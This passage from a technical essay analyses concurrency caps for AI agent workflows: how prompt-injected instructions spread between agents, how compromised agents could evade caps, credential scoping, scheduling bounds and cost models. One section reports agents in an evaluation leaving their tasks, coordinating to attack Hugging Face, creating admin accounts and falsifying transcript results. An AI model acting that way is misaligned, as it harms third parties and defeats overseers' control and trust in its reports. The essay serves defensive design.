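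The delay will probably be much longer than fifteen minutes, though, because the attacker can also tell agents to finish the edit properly. A rule that counts failures would then never stop the run, as with the wrong time limit.

An attacker can also use the controls to stop the team's work. If three failures halt a run, anyone who can make three tasks fail can halt it. A low cap also makes it easier to block a workflow by making agents hang, because each hung agent keeps its slot. An attacker would need to hang only 5 agents to block a workflow with a cap of 5, compared with 50 for a cap of 50. Jing and colleagues describe a similar attack called CORBA, in which a message passes through a network of agents and blocks their work. A time limit on each task would free the slots, at least until the next agents read the message.

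### The reproduction number

An attack becomes harder to contain when compromised agents pass the instruction on. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infectious diseases. If each message reaches a different agent:

R = messages that other agents read × chance that each message succeeds

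With 10 messages, each with a 5 percent chance of success, R is 0.5. Each round of spread is then half the size of the one before, so one compromised agent leads to an average of two in total, counting itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

With 40 messages, R is 2, so each round is twice the size of the one before. After seven rounds the total would be 255, more than the 200 tasks in the run.

Real spread would be less regular. Even when R is 2, there is a 13 percent chance that all 40 of the first agent's messages fail (0.95^40), and about one outbreak in five dies out early. The larger ones slow down as more messages go to agents that are already compromised. If messages reach agents at random, a standard formula from epidemiology gives the share z that the attack eventually reaches:

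z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

For R = 2, z is about 0.8, or 160 of the 200 agents.

### When a cap reduces contacts

A cap lowers R only if it reduces the number of agents that read a compromised agent's messages. It does so when agents can message only those running at the same time. Suppose each task takes ten minutes and a compromised agent sends one message to every agent it overlaps with. At a cap of c, c − 1 other agents are running when it starts, and about c − 1 more replace them before it finishes, so it can reach about 2(c − 1) agents.

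The table compares this with an agent that writes the instruction into a shared notes file, which 100 later tasks read. The instruction has a 5 percent chance of succeeding each time a task reads it. All figures are calculations.

| Cap | Agents it can message while it runs | R with messages to running agents | R with a note that 100 later tasks read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
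| 11 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 16 | 30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 21 | 40 | 2 | 5 |

With direct messages, the spread tends to die out at caps below 11. The estimate is somewhat high, because an agent compromised halfway through its task has less time to send messages.

It isn't safe to base a cap on the threshold, however, because the attacker influences the success rate. A better-worded message that works 10 percent of the time would lower the threshold from 11 to 6. The attacker can keep trying new wordings, and the team probably won't know the success rate of any of them.

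A concurrency cap also does nothing if messages are stored until agents read them. A compromised agent could leave 40 messages in mailboxes that later agents open when they start, and R would then be 2 even if only one agent ran at a time. A limit on messages would work better. If each agent can send only ten and each message has only one reader, R stays at 0.5 whatever the concurrency cap.

### Instructions that outlast the agent

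A note in a shared file outlasts the agent that wrote it, so later agents can still read it even if only one agent runs at a time. If each of the 100 later agents independently has a 5 percent chance of obeying the note, the chance that none does is only 0.6 percent (0.95^100). Jing and colleagues describe several attacks on agents' memory that keep working after the original interaction ends. They warn that the damage is much harder to undo when memory is shared.

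A lower cap can still give people more time to find the note before it compromises more agents. If someone deletes it after fifteen minutes, about 24 new tasks will have started at a cap of 16, compared with seven or eight at a cap of 5. On average, 1.2 more agents will have been compromised at the higher cap and 0.4 at the lower one.

Deleting the original note may not be enough, because any of those agents could have copied the instruction elsewhere, such as into a code comment. Records of what each agent read and wrote, like those Airlock keeps, would help the team find the copies.

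Experiments on false claims suggest that R can be high among agents that repeatedly read each other's messages. Xie and colleagues fitted the rates at which agents in a team of five pass on and drop a claim. At those rates, an agent would hold the claim for about 40 rounds and, in a large enough team, could pass it to about 59 others (0.37 × 4 ÷ 0.025). R for an attack could be much lower, because agents may be more willing to repeat a false claim than to obey a harmful instruction.

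### Throttling computer viruses

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard tried limiting how quickly a computer could contact new machines. He observed that an infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, whereas a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. His throttle let connections to recent contacts through and put the rest in a queue, which released about one a second. This hardly affected normal web browsing, but it would greatly slow the spread of a virus that tried hundreds of new connections a second.

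The queue also helped detect infections, because an uninfected computer rarely built up a long one. When Twycross and Williamson tested a working version in 2003, it stopped a real worm, Nimda, in under a second.

The throttle protects other machines from the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many people install it. Wong and colleagues, in *Dynamic Quarantine of Internet Worms* (2004), found that limits on individual computers slow a worm only in proportion to the number of computers that have them. If half the computers have no throttle, the worm spreads at roughly half its original speed. Limits on the network's backbone, which carries traffic for many computers, were much more effective.

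The equivalent of the backbone for agents would be a single service that carries all their messages. It could limit how many new recipients each agent contacts, and raise an alert when an agent that normally writes to two others tries to reach 40. Like the original throttle, it would miss an attack that spreads slowly or through a channel it doesn't control, such as the notes file.

### Enforcing the cap against an attacker

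A cap holds against a compromised agent only if the agent can't change it or get around it. An agent that has begun to follow an attacker's instructions may ignore an instruction such as "start no more than five helpers". A cap set in a settings file is little better if the agent can edit the file.

Software outside the agents therefore has to keep the count. Zhan and colleagues built the system beneath Airlock this way. An agent can start another only by sending a request to a separate program on its machine, which checks the agent's permissions, records the request and queues the new task. The system doesn't rely on agents to report their own activity.

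The protection is limited because Zhan and colleagues assume that agents don't adapt their behavior to evade the system, and that nobody has compromised the controlling program or the operating system beneath it. Those assumptions are reasonable for an agent that passes on a wrong date, but less so for one skilled at finding security flaws.

The cap also has to cover every way of starting an agent. An agent with access to a command line might launch a second copy of the agent software, schedule a job to run later, or open an issue that triggers another workflow. If the orchestrator counts only the tasks it starts itself, any number of agents started in these ways could run despite a cap of 16.

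Some agents will be beyond the team's control. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organization governs every agent, those that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company's controls cover every agent only in the first kind. If a compromised agent sends messages to a supplier's agents, the company's concurrency limit doesn't apply to them, and the supplier may not have one.

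Finally, each task needs to start from a clean state, with a fresh copy of the files and no notes from earlier agents. Agents then cannot learn from one another's work, but a team could let them pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a file name and a test result, which leave little room for a hidden instruction.

### One powerful credential

The harm a compromised agent can do depends more on its credentials than on how many other agents are running. Suppose a project has 200 files and 16 running agents, each with a credential that lets it change only its own file. An attacker who compromises all 16 agents can damage 16 files. If the agents instead share a credential for the whole project, an attacker who compromises one agent can damage all 200 files, even if the limit allows only one agent to run at a time.

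A shared credential also makes rare failures much more serious. If each of the 200 agents has a 5 percent chance of obeying a hidden instruction to delete everything it can, about ten will obey over the whole run. The team loses about ten files if the agents have separate credentials, but if they share one, the first agent to obey deletes the project. The chance that at least one obeys is more than 99.99 percent, whatever the cap.

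Permissions also need to stay narrow when agents start other agents. In Zhan and colleagues' system, a new agent can do only what both its parent and the administrator allow:

child's permissions ⊆ administrator's permissions for that agent ∩ parent's permissions

For example, the administrator may let a testing agent change both the program and its tests. But if its parent agent can change only the tests, the testing agent is limited to the tests too. A compromised agent therefore can't gain wider access by starting a more powerful helper.

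Separate credentials are also easier to withdraw. If a team suspects one agent, it can revoke that agent's access and leave the other 15 working, whereas revoking a shared credential stops all 16. But separation fails if agents can pass credentials to each other. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by keeping credentials for devices and the messaging system in the controlling program, so agents can't pass them on.

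### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left their assigned tasks, exchanged messages and took on work from one another. Although no outside attacker had compromised them, the incident shows some of the problems that compromised agents could cause.

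The two main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the agents' behavior up to July 13. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on its investigation.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the evaluation but advise that the run doesn't need to stop. |
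| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI pauses a number of evaluations, revokes the agents' credentials and replaces the service they had used to exchange messages. |
| July 7 | Evaluations resume. Over the next days, OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents. |
| July 8 | Newly started agents begin exchanging messages again. |
| July 11 | The attack on Hugging Face grows rapidly. |
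| July 12 | Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same time. METR doesn't know why. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
| July 19–20 | After another alert, OpenAI stops the active runs and blocks new ones. |

According to METR, 53 agents had posted on the main message board within three hours of its first message, and 76 within six hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

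These counts don't give a value for R because many agents found the board themselves while looking for ways around tasks they couldn't complete, and OpenAI launched further groups on July 10 and 11. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small minority.

Agents with impossible tasks were much more likely to be involved. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents allowed more reasoning also joined more often. Removing the impossible tasks or shortening the runs might therefore have reduced participation without changing how many agents ran at once.

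Restoring a clean state by erasing files can't remove a habit that a model learned in training. After the first halt, OpenAI replaced the service and erased the old messages, but agents started a new board about a day after the evaluations resumed. The model behind most of the activity had been trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to it.

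On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. During the cleanup, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. If OpenAI had only stopped the agents, these storage areas and accounts would still have been there for the next run.

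Records the agents produced were also unreliable. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found that an agent had falsified some of the commands or results. The examples it saw were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may concern different records, but a stop rule would be safer if it relied on logs that agents can't reach.

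Most of the delay came before anyone recognized the problem. About eleven days passed between the first message after the restart and July 19, when OpenAI began stopping the runs. It did so about five and a half hours after that day's alert arrived. OpenAI says, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

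OpenAI's planned changes include stricter isolation, wider monitoring, changes to training and faster shutdown, but not a cap on the number of agents. METR's investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards. METR does consider scale part of the explanation, because tens of thousands of agents started together and some could run for days, which let them organize large projects. It also believes the group reached some goals a single agent probably couldn't have, but says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped.

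None of this shows that a cap would have prevented the attack. A cap would have left fewer agents to share the work at once. But the messages stayed on the board, so agents that started later could still have found them and joined in, as many did on July 10 and 11.

OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. Such tools need a complete list of what is running, as OpenAI's own cleanup shows. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the family of models behind the attack was shut down, but they later found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on July 29.

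## How much speed does a limit cost, and when does it make work faster?

With a low cap, a fault can damage fewer tasks at once, but a job can also stretch from an hour to more than a day. The slowdown depends on how much of the work agents can do in parallel and whether they interfere with each other. When agents compete for memory, model requests or the same files, the job can finish sooner under a lower cap.

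### Graham's bound

Suppose some of the 200 files depend on others, so their agents have to wait. Each file still takes ten minutes, for a total of 2,000 agent-minutes. The longest chain of dependent files, called the critical path, contains three files and takes 30 minutes. The workflow can't finish faster than that, however many slots it has.

The mathematician Ronald Graham studied this kind of problem at Bell Labs, for computers with several processors, in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966). His result limits the makespan, which is the time from the start of a workflow to the end of its last task:

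makespan ≤ total work ÷ c + (1 − 1/c) × critical path

The bound applies to any scheduler that never leaves a slot idle while a task is ready. Garey and Graham (1975), in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*, describe such a rule, in which an idle processor takes the first unstarted task on the list that is allowed to run. The slot counter from the first example does the same, as long as tasks join the queue only when their inputs are ready.

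The reasoning behind the bound takes four steps:

1. A slot can be idle only when every ready task is already running.
2. At such a moment, the next task in the longest remaining chain must be running, so that chain is getting shorter. This can happen for at most 30 minutes in total.
3. During those minutes at least one slot is busy, so at most c − 1 are idle. The total idle time is therefore at most (c − 1) × 30 minutes.
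4. The slots' combined time, c × makespan, equals the work plus the idle time. Dividing by c gives the bound.

The table compares the bound with the shortest possible time, which is the longer of the critical path and the work divided by c. All figures are calculations.

| Cap | Work ÷ c | Shortest possible time | Graham's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 min | 400 min | 424 min |
| 16 | 125 min | 125 min | 153 min |
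| 50 | 40 min | 40 min | 69 min |
| 67 | 30 min | 30 min | 59 min |
| 100 | 20 min | 30 min | 50 min |
| 200 | 10 min | 30 min | 40 min |

The gains shrink quickly. A sixth slot lowers the bound by 66 minutes, a seventeenth by about seven minutes, and a sixty-eighth by 26 seconds. At a cap of about 67, the work divided by c equals the critical path, and above that cap dependencies limit speed more than the number of slots does. Raising the cap from 67 to 200 lowers the bound by about 20 minutes but could triple the number of tasks a fault reaches at once.

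### When an extra slot slows a workflow down

The bound always falls as the cap rises, but the actual running time can go up. Graham's paper was about such cases, which he called anomalies. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give an example with nine tasks, here in minutes:

- Task 1 takes three minutes, and task 9, which takes nine, has to wait for it.
- Task 4 takes two minutes, and tasks 5 to 8, which take four each, have to wait for it.
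- Tasks 2 and 3 take two minutes each, and nothing depends on them.

With three slots, tasks 1, 2 and 3 start together, and task 4 starts at minute 2. Task 9 starts at minute 3, as soon as task 1 is done, and the workflow ends at minute 12.

With four slots, task 4 starts immediately and finishes at minute 2, so tasks 5, 6 and 7 take the free slots. Task 8 is ahead of task 9 in the queue and takes the next free slot at minute 3. Task 9 waits until minute 6, and the workflow ends at minute 15, three minutes later than with three slots.

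Moving task 9 ahead of task 8 in the queue brings the time back to 12 minutes. The order of tasks can matter more than the number of slots. In an example from the 1966 paper, three processors finish the same tasks in either three or five time units, depending only on the order of the list.

An orchestrator that has the dependency graph can start the longest chains first. This is harder with agents than with ordinary programs, because nobody knows in advance how long an agent will take. According to the slides, finding the best order requires a search, which usually takes far more computation than following a simple rule.

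### Shared resources and merging

Graham's bound assumes that a task takes the same time whether five or fifty agents are running, but agents share limited resources, so a task can take longer when more of them run at once.

Rate limits are the simplest case. If a model provider allows 60 requests a minute and each agent sends four, 15 agents use up the whole allowance. A sixteenth agent adds no speed, and without coordinated retries it may cause failures, as in the HiveMind tests.

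Agents on the same machine can also interfere with each other. Worktrees keep their files apart, but *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that the agents still share ports, databases and external services. If two agents run their tests at the same time, one may reset the database while the other is reading it. A team can give each agent its own database and range of ports, but this takes more memory and setup time.

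The team also has to merge the finished files. If it merges them one at a time and tests after each merge, 200 files at one minute per merge take 200 minutes, whatever the cap on agents. Ten agents already finish a file a minute, so adding more would only lengthen the line of files waiting to merge.

Conflicts make this worse as the cap rises. Suppose the 200 files are independent again, each task overlaps in time with about 2(c − 1) others, and each overlapping pair has a 0.5 percent chance of making conflicting changes. Suppose also that a clean merge takes 30 seconds and each conflict adds five minutes. The run then has about c − 1 conflicts, and merging takes about 100 + 5(c − 1) minutes.

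| Cap | Agents' work | Merging | Approximate time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 min | 120 min | 400 min |
| 13 | 154 min | 160 min | 160 min |
| 16 | 125 min | 175 min | 175 min |
| 50 | 40 min | 345 min | 345 min |

Merging happens while the agents work, so the run lasts as long as whichever takes longer. With these invented rates, the run is fastest with a cap of about 13 and takes more than twice as long with a cap of 50. The real numbers will differ, but the pattern is likely wherever conflicts increase with the number of agents and somebody has to resolve them one by one.

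### The CAID study

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested teams of coding agents that merge their work in this way. In the paper's system, CAID, a manager agent draws up a dependency graph and assigns tasks to "engineer" agents. Each engineer works in its own worktree, runs tests, and submits its changes. If the changes conflict with the main version, the same engineer has to fix them.

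The researchers used two sets of tasks. In Commit0-Lite, agents must write Python libraries that pass a set of tests, and in PaperBench, they must reproduce research papers in code. The researchers compared one agent working alone with teams of four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

| Task set and model | Score, one agent | Score, team | Time, one agent | Time, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
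| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 693 s | 1,583 s |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 752 s | 1,909 s |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 871 s | 1,388 s |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 1,804 s | 2,080 s |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2,525 s | 3,042 s |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1,178 s | 1,449 s |

In every case, the teams scored higher but took longer. Geng and Neubig attribute the extra time partly to merging, which remains sequential. The teams also did more work. On Commit0-Lite with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team took about 313 steps and the single agent about 85, so the team did 3.7 times as many steps in 2.3 times the time. Working in parallel reduced the time per step, but the extra steps added more time than this saved.

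The researchers then tried teams of two, four and eight. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers scored higher than two, but eight scored lower than four and cost more. On PaperBench, adding engineers beyond two brought little improvement, while time and cost kept rising. In *CAID*, a blog post about the study, Vaughan draws on these results to recommend that Codex users set a cap of four for writing code and two for analysis. He writes that accuracy on PaperBench fell beyond two engineers, but Geng and Neubig describe a minimal gain.

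The results don't isolate the effect of a cap. The manager divides the work into at most as many groups as there are engineers, so a larger team also gets smaller pieces and has more to merge. A cap of eight could have a quite different effect on 200 separate files, where the pieces are already fixed.

The manager's choice of tasks may also matter more than the number of agents. In two runs on a library called minitorch, one team passed 8.7 percent of the tests and another passed 34.3 percent. A single agent passed 17.4 percent. The weaker team's manager had never assigned a file that many other files depended on. Graham's bound doesn't cover such failures because it assumes that every task eventually gets done.

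Isolation also affected the results. When engineers shared one workspace and were only told to keep out of each other's way, the Claude team scored 55.5 percent on PaperBench, below the single agent. With separate worktrees, it scored 63.3 percent.

### Agents that push each other out of memory

Some of the strongest evidence that a cap can save time comes from the servers that run the models. When a model reads a conversation, the server stores intermediate results for each piece of text in the KV cache, which is held in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). The next time the agent sends its conversation, the server can reuse those results and process only the new text.

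Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, studied what happens when many agents share this memory. Each agent's conversation grows with every step, so it takes up more and more space. The problem develops as follows:

1. An agent stops to run a tool, such as a test suite. Its stored conversation sits unused.
2. Other agents keep generating text and fill the memory. The server makes room by deleting whatever it has left unused for longest, which is often the waiting agent's conversation.
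3. The agent returns, and the server has to process its whole conversation again. This takes time and space, so the server deletes another agent's conversation.

The researchers call this "middle-phase thrashing". In a run with the model DeepSeek-V3, nearly 90 percent of the text the server needed was already in memory at first. This share, called the hit rate, then fell sharply and stayed low for most of the run, although the memory was 80 to 100 percent full. Repeated processing took 49.1 percent of the total time. Adding agents during this phase made the whole batch slower.

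Their remedy, CONCUR, is a program that runs between the agents and the server and caps the number of active agents. An agent above the cap pauses between steps and keeps its progress. The researchers compared CONCUR with the same server without a cap, with a fixed cap on simultaneous requests, and with HiCache, which moves stored conversations to the computer's ordinary memory instead of deleting them. The table gives the time, in seconds, to finish each batch.

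| Model, batch size and GPUs | No cap | Cap on requests | HiCache | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 256, 8 GPUs | 1,480 | 2,049 | 976 | 362 |
| Qwen3-32B, 256, 4 GPUs | 2,213 | 1,089 | 1,678 | 757 |
| Qwen3-32B, 256, 2 GPUs | 2,527 | 1,383 | 1,112 | 846 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16, 16 GPUs | 873 | 861 | 2,559 | 521 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32, 16 GPUs | 1,226 | 1,367 | 2,277 | 1,018 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 40, 16 GPUs | 3,877 | 2,903 | 2,320 | 2,043 |

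CONCUR was fastest in every row. It was 4.09 times as fast as running with no cap in the first row and 1.20 times as fast in the fifth. The cap on requests cut the time by about half in two rows but made the batch 38 percent slower in the first and 12 percent slower in the fifth.

The cap on requests helps less because it doesn't limit how many agents are open, so all their conversations still have to share the server's cache. While an agent waits to send its next request, the server may delete its stored conversation. With 40 DeepSeek agents, the cache hit rate was 35 percent without a cap, 32 percent with the request cap and 73 percent with CONCUR.

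### How a cap can adjust itself

CONCUR changes its cap during the run with a rule borrowed from internet traffic control, called additive increase and multiplicative decrease (AIMD). The cap rises by a fixed amount while there is room and falls by a fixed proportion when there is congestion. With the researchers' settings:

- If less than 20 percent of the memory is in use, the cap rises by 2.
- If more than 50 percent is in use and the hit rate is below 20 percent, the cap falls by half.
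- Otherwise, the cap stays the same.

A short run with invented readings shows how this works, starting from a cap of 16:

| Check | Memory in use | Hit rate | New cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 18 |
| 2 | 14% | 90% | 20 |
| 3 | 18% | 88% | 22 |
| 4 | 35% | 80% | 22 |
| 5 | 60% | 45% | 22 |
| 6 | 75% | 15% | 11 |
| 7 | 40% | 50% | 11 |
| 8 | 15% | 85% | 13 |

At the fifth check the memory is fairly full, but the server can still reuse much of it, so the cap doesn't change. At the sixth, thrashing has begun and the cap drops by half. It then takes six increases to get back above 22. The rule lowers the cap faster than it raises it because a cap that is slightly too low wastes some capacity, while one that is too high makes the server repeat work, and the computation needed to repeat it rises steeply as conversations grow.

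Chen and colleagues also tested fixed caps of 30, 32, 64 and 128 agents with Qwen3-32B on two GPUs. Runs capped at 30 to 64 agents were faster than uncapped runs but sometimes left the GPUs underused, and the thrashing returned at 128. CONCUR was 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast as the fixed caps. If that range covers all four caps, the fixed-cap runs took between about 1,270 and 2,450 seconds.

The paper's main table gives CONCUR's time in this test as 846 seconds, but the text gives it as 846 milliseconds, and a later table also labels the same figures as milliseconds. Seconds must be right, since 256 agents can't each work through many steps in less than a second.

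According to the text, CONCUR's advantage grows as the number of GPUs falls, but in the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest speed-up is with eight GPUs.

The speed-up also depends on the settings. On eight GPUs, raising the upper memory threshold from 50 to 80 percent increased the time from 362 to 1,898 seconds. Reducing the lower threshold from 20 to 10 percent increased it to 2,894 seconds, because the memory was rarely empty enough for the cap to rise. Both times are longer than the 1,480 seconds without a cap. The paper's main result uses the best settings from this comparison, so it may overstate CONCUR's speed-up on Qwen3-32B. The same settings produced smaller gains on DeepSeek-V3.

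A team that pays for a commercial model can't see the provider's memory, so it can't use this exact rule. It would have to adjust its cap based on delays and rate-limit errors, as HiveMind does.

### Tasks started and tasks completed correctly

CONCUR's tests measured how soon a batch finished. *ORACLE* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) also counted correct results. Its agents had 15 minutes for each of 108 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. One of two GPUs ran a larger Qwen model, and the other ran a smaller, weaker one. A task counted as resolved only if the agent finished in time and its fix passed the tests.

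ORACLE sets aside GPU memory for each task before it starts, based on the peak memory use of earlier tasks. If there isn't enough memory, the task waits. If the wait for the larger model looks too long, ORACLE can send the task to the smaller one. The researchers compared this with a static cap of 27 tasks on the larger model and 42 on the smaller.

| Setup | Resolved, 64 tasks at once | Resolved per hour | Resolved, 96 tasks at once | Resolved per hour |
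|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further limit | 40 | 82 | 22 | 66 |
| Static cap | 56 | 112 | 57 | 100 |
| ORACLE without switching models | 54 | 99 | 51 | 94 |
| ORACLE | 57 | 159 | 52 | 130 |

The experiment capped how many tasks could start at once. With no further limit, raising this cap from 64 to 96 cut the number of resolved tasks from 40 to 22. All 108 tasks started in both cases, but the server answered more slowly at 96, and more agents probably ran out of time.

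Total running time alone would have made the run without a further limit look better. Going by the hourly rates, it took about 20 minutes for the 96 tasks, compared with about 34 minutes under the static cap, but it resolved 22 tasks instead of 57. A team comparing caps should therefore count correct results per hour, and also the tasks it will have to run again.

The static cap resolved about as many tasks as ORACLE, and slightly more per hour than the version of ORACLE that couldn't switch models. Most of ORACLE's extra speed therefore seems to come from using the idle smaller model rather than from a better limit. But the comparison favored the static cap, because the researchers based its two values on the number of tasks ORACLE had admitted in an earlier run. A team without such a run would have to find good values by trial and error. The researchers ran each setup only once, so small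 differences could be due to chance.

Limiting tasks slowed them down when there was enough memory. With only 32 tasks at once, ORACLE made each task wait about two minutes, and tasks took about five minutes longer in total than without it. With 64, ORACLE made almost no difference. With 96, tasks finished slightly sooner on average, but the gain was within the margin of error.

### Memory on the agents' own machine

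Agents also use ordinary memory on the machine where they run their tools. Each agent usually has a sandbox, an isolated environment for its files and programs. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding agent whose sandbox briefly needed 469 MB during a command and then kept about 150 MB while the agent waited for the model. With many agents, these idle sandboxes can fill the machine's memory. The operating system then kills programs, and the orchestrator has to restart their tasks.

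The researchers tested fixed caps on machines with different amounts of memory. The best cap that avoided all failures was two agents with 8 GB, six with 12 GB and eight with 16 GB. Without a cap, 20 to 70 percent of attempts succeeded. A cap copied from a larger machine could cause failures on a smaller one, even for the same workflow.

The same work finished two to almost five times as fast under TenonAgent as under the fixed caps it was compared with. TenonAgent shuts down idle sandboxes when memory runs low and rebuilds them when the agent needs them again. It also predicts how much memory each command will use and delays any that won't fit.

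In another test with 8 GB, the full system ran up to 34 sandboxes at once and finished in 1,276 seconds. Without its check on new commands, it ran up to 42, had one memory failure and took 1,489 seconds. With a cruder memory forecast, it ran at most 20 and took 2,441 seconds. Running too many or too few agents slowed the work, although the versions also differed in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues also report a sweep of limits on how many sandboxes could start or stop at the same time, in which a limit of two was fastest. Starting and stopping sandboxes both use the disk, so allowing more than two at once slowed them down, and higher limits led to timeouts. This wasn't a limit on agents, so a machine can work best with more than 30 sandboxes open but at most two starting or stopping at once.

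Most of these tests replayed recorded commands, so the agents couldn't respond to problems. In tests with live agents, run five times per setup, TenonAgent saved time without a noticeable change in accuracy. It saved little time when memory was plentiful. With 16 GB, one set of tasks took 9.3 minutes with TenonAgent and 9.6 minutes without any control.

### Self-adjusting caps and faulty work

These systems prevent congestion, which is a different problem from containing a fault. A self-adjusting cap responds to memory use or delays, and wrong results may not affect either.

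In the expired credential example, where each agent gives up after ten seconds, conversations are short and GPU memory stays nearly empty. If CONCUR's rule starts with a cap of 16 and checks every ten seconds, it raises the cap to 18, then 20, then 22, and so on. The last of the 200 tasks starts after 80 seconds, compared with two minutes under a fixed cap of 16. The rule speeds up the failure because quick failures and spare capacity produce the same readings.

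Slower mistakes are more worrying, because somebody might have caught them in time with a lower cap. If the cap has climbed from 16 to 40 before the instruction with the wrong time limit goes out, a fifteen-minute delay exposes about 100 tasks instead of 40. TenonAgent has the same weakness, because it limits sandboxes with growing memory to between one and four when memory is running low, but lets every open sandbox run when memory is plentiful.

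Some faults cause congestion. An agent stuck in a loop keeps adding to its conversation, and enough stuck agents would fill the memory and lower the cap. This would slow the start of new tasks, but it would also pause healthy agents, because the rule doesn't distinguish them from stuck ones.

A fixed maximum would keep a self-adjusting cap from rising too far. With a maximum of 16, the rule could still lower the cap during congestion, and the estimated number of tasks affected by a wrong instruction would stay at about 40. The orchestrator could also raise the cap only after finished tasks pass a check, so that increases depend on correct work as well as free memory.

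## How should the limit be chosen, and where should it sit?

Choosing a concurrency limit means weighing waiting against repairs. A team that can roughly estimate the cost of each can calculate which limit has the lowest expected total cost. The model here uses invented figures for illustration, and nobody seems to have tested one like it on real agent runs.

### A simple cost model

Suppose each minute of the 200-file job costs k dollars, perhaps because an engineer is waiting for it. A run has probability q of containing a common-cause fault, and each affected task costs L dollars to find and repair. The N tasks take NW/c minutes in total, and the fault reaches about c(1 + D/W) of them, so:

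expected cost = kNW/c + qLc(1 + D/W)

Raising the cap shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

c = √(kNW ÷ (qL(1 + D/W)))

With ten-minute tasks, a fifteen-minute detection delay, k at $1, q at 5 percent and L at $200, the best cap is about 9.

| Cap | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400 | $125 | $525 |
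| 9 | $222 | $225 | $447 |
| 16 | $125 | $400 | $525 |
| 50 | $40 | $1,250 | $1,290 |
| 200 | $10 | $2,000 | $2,010 |

The total changes slowly near its minimum. If a team overestimates q or L by a factor of four, its cap will be half as large as it should be, but the total will be only 25 percent above the minimum.

Faster detection saves more here than a better cap. If admission stops as soon as the fault begins, the best cap rises to about 14 and the cost falls to $283. A team that kept its cap at 16 but stopped admission immediately would pay $285, while a team with the best cap and a fifteen-minute delay would pay $447.

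The best cap also depends on how much waiting costs. If the job runs overnight and a minute of waiting costs only ten cents, the best cap is about 3, and the run takes eleven hours.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula doesn't account for the 200-file limit on the damage a fault can do. If a damaged file costs $5 to fix, the formula gives a cap of about 57, at a cost of $71. Running all 200 at once would cost $60, because the whole job would finish in ten minutes and the worst possible damage is small. With these figures, a cap isn't worth using to contain damage when repairs cost less than about $8 per file, though the team may still need one to protect its computer.

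A very long delay has the same effect, because the fault then reaches almost every file even at a low cap. The low cap would slow the run and give almost no protection.

The probability q is hard to estimate. A team that has seen one such fault in 20 runs might take q to be 5 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent. The best cap is 4 if q is at the top of that range, while having no containment cap is best if q is at the bottom.

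The model also leaves out the critical path and contention. With a 30-minute critical path, the cost of waiting could not fall below $30, and contention could make that cost rise again at high caps.

Finally, an average can hide a ruinous run. With a cap of 9, the one run in twenty that has a fault damages about 22 files and costs $4,500. That may be acceptable for code, but not for payments or deleted records. A team that can tolerate at most M affected tasks needs a hard ceiling instead:

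c ≤ M ÷ (1 + D/W)

The ceiling is 4 for ten tasks and 0.4 for one. In the second case even a cap of 1 is too high, so somebody has to approve each action before the agent takes it. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of approval for actions with large or irreversible effects, and would let automated rules handle reversible, low-risk ones.

### Caps at different levels

*Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* describes the product's cap of 16 agents as applying to each run, so a company running ten workflows at once could have 160 agents. If all ten workflows share a faulty credential, the fifteen-minute estimate rises from 40 tasks to 400.

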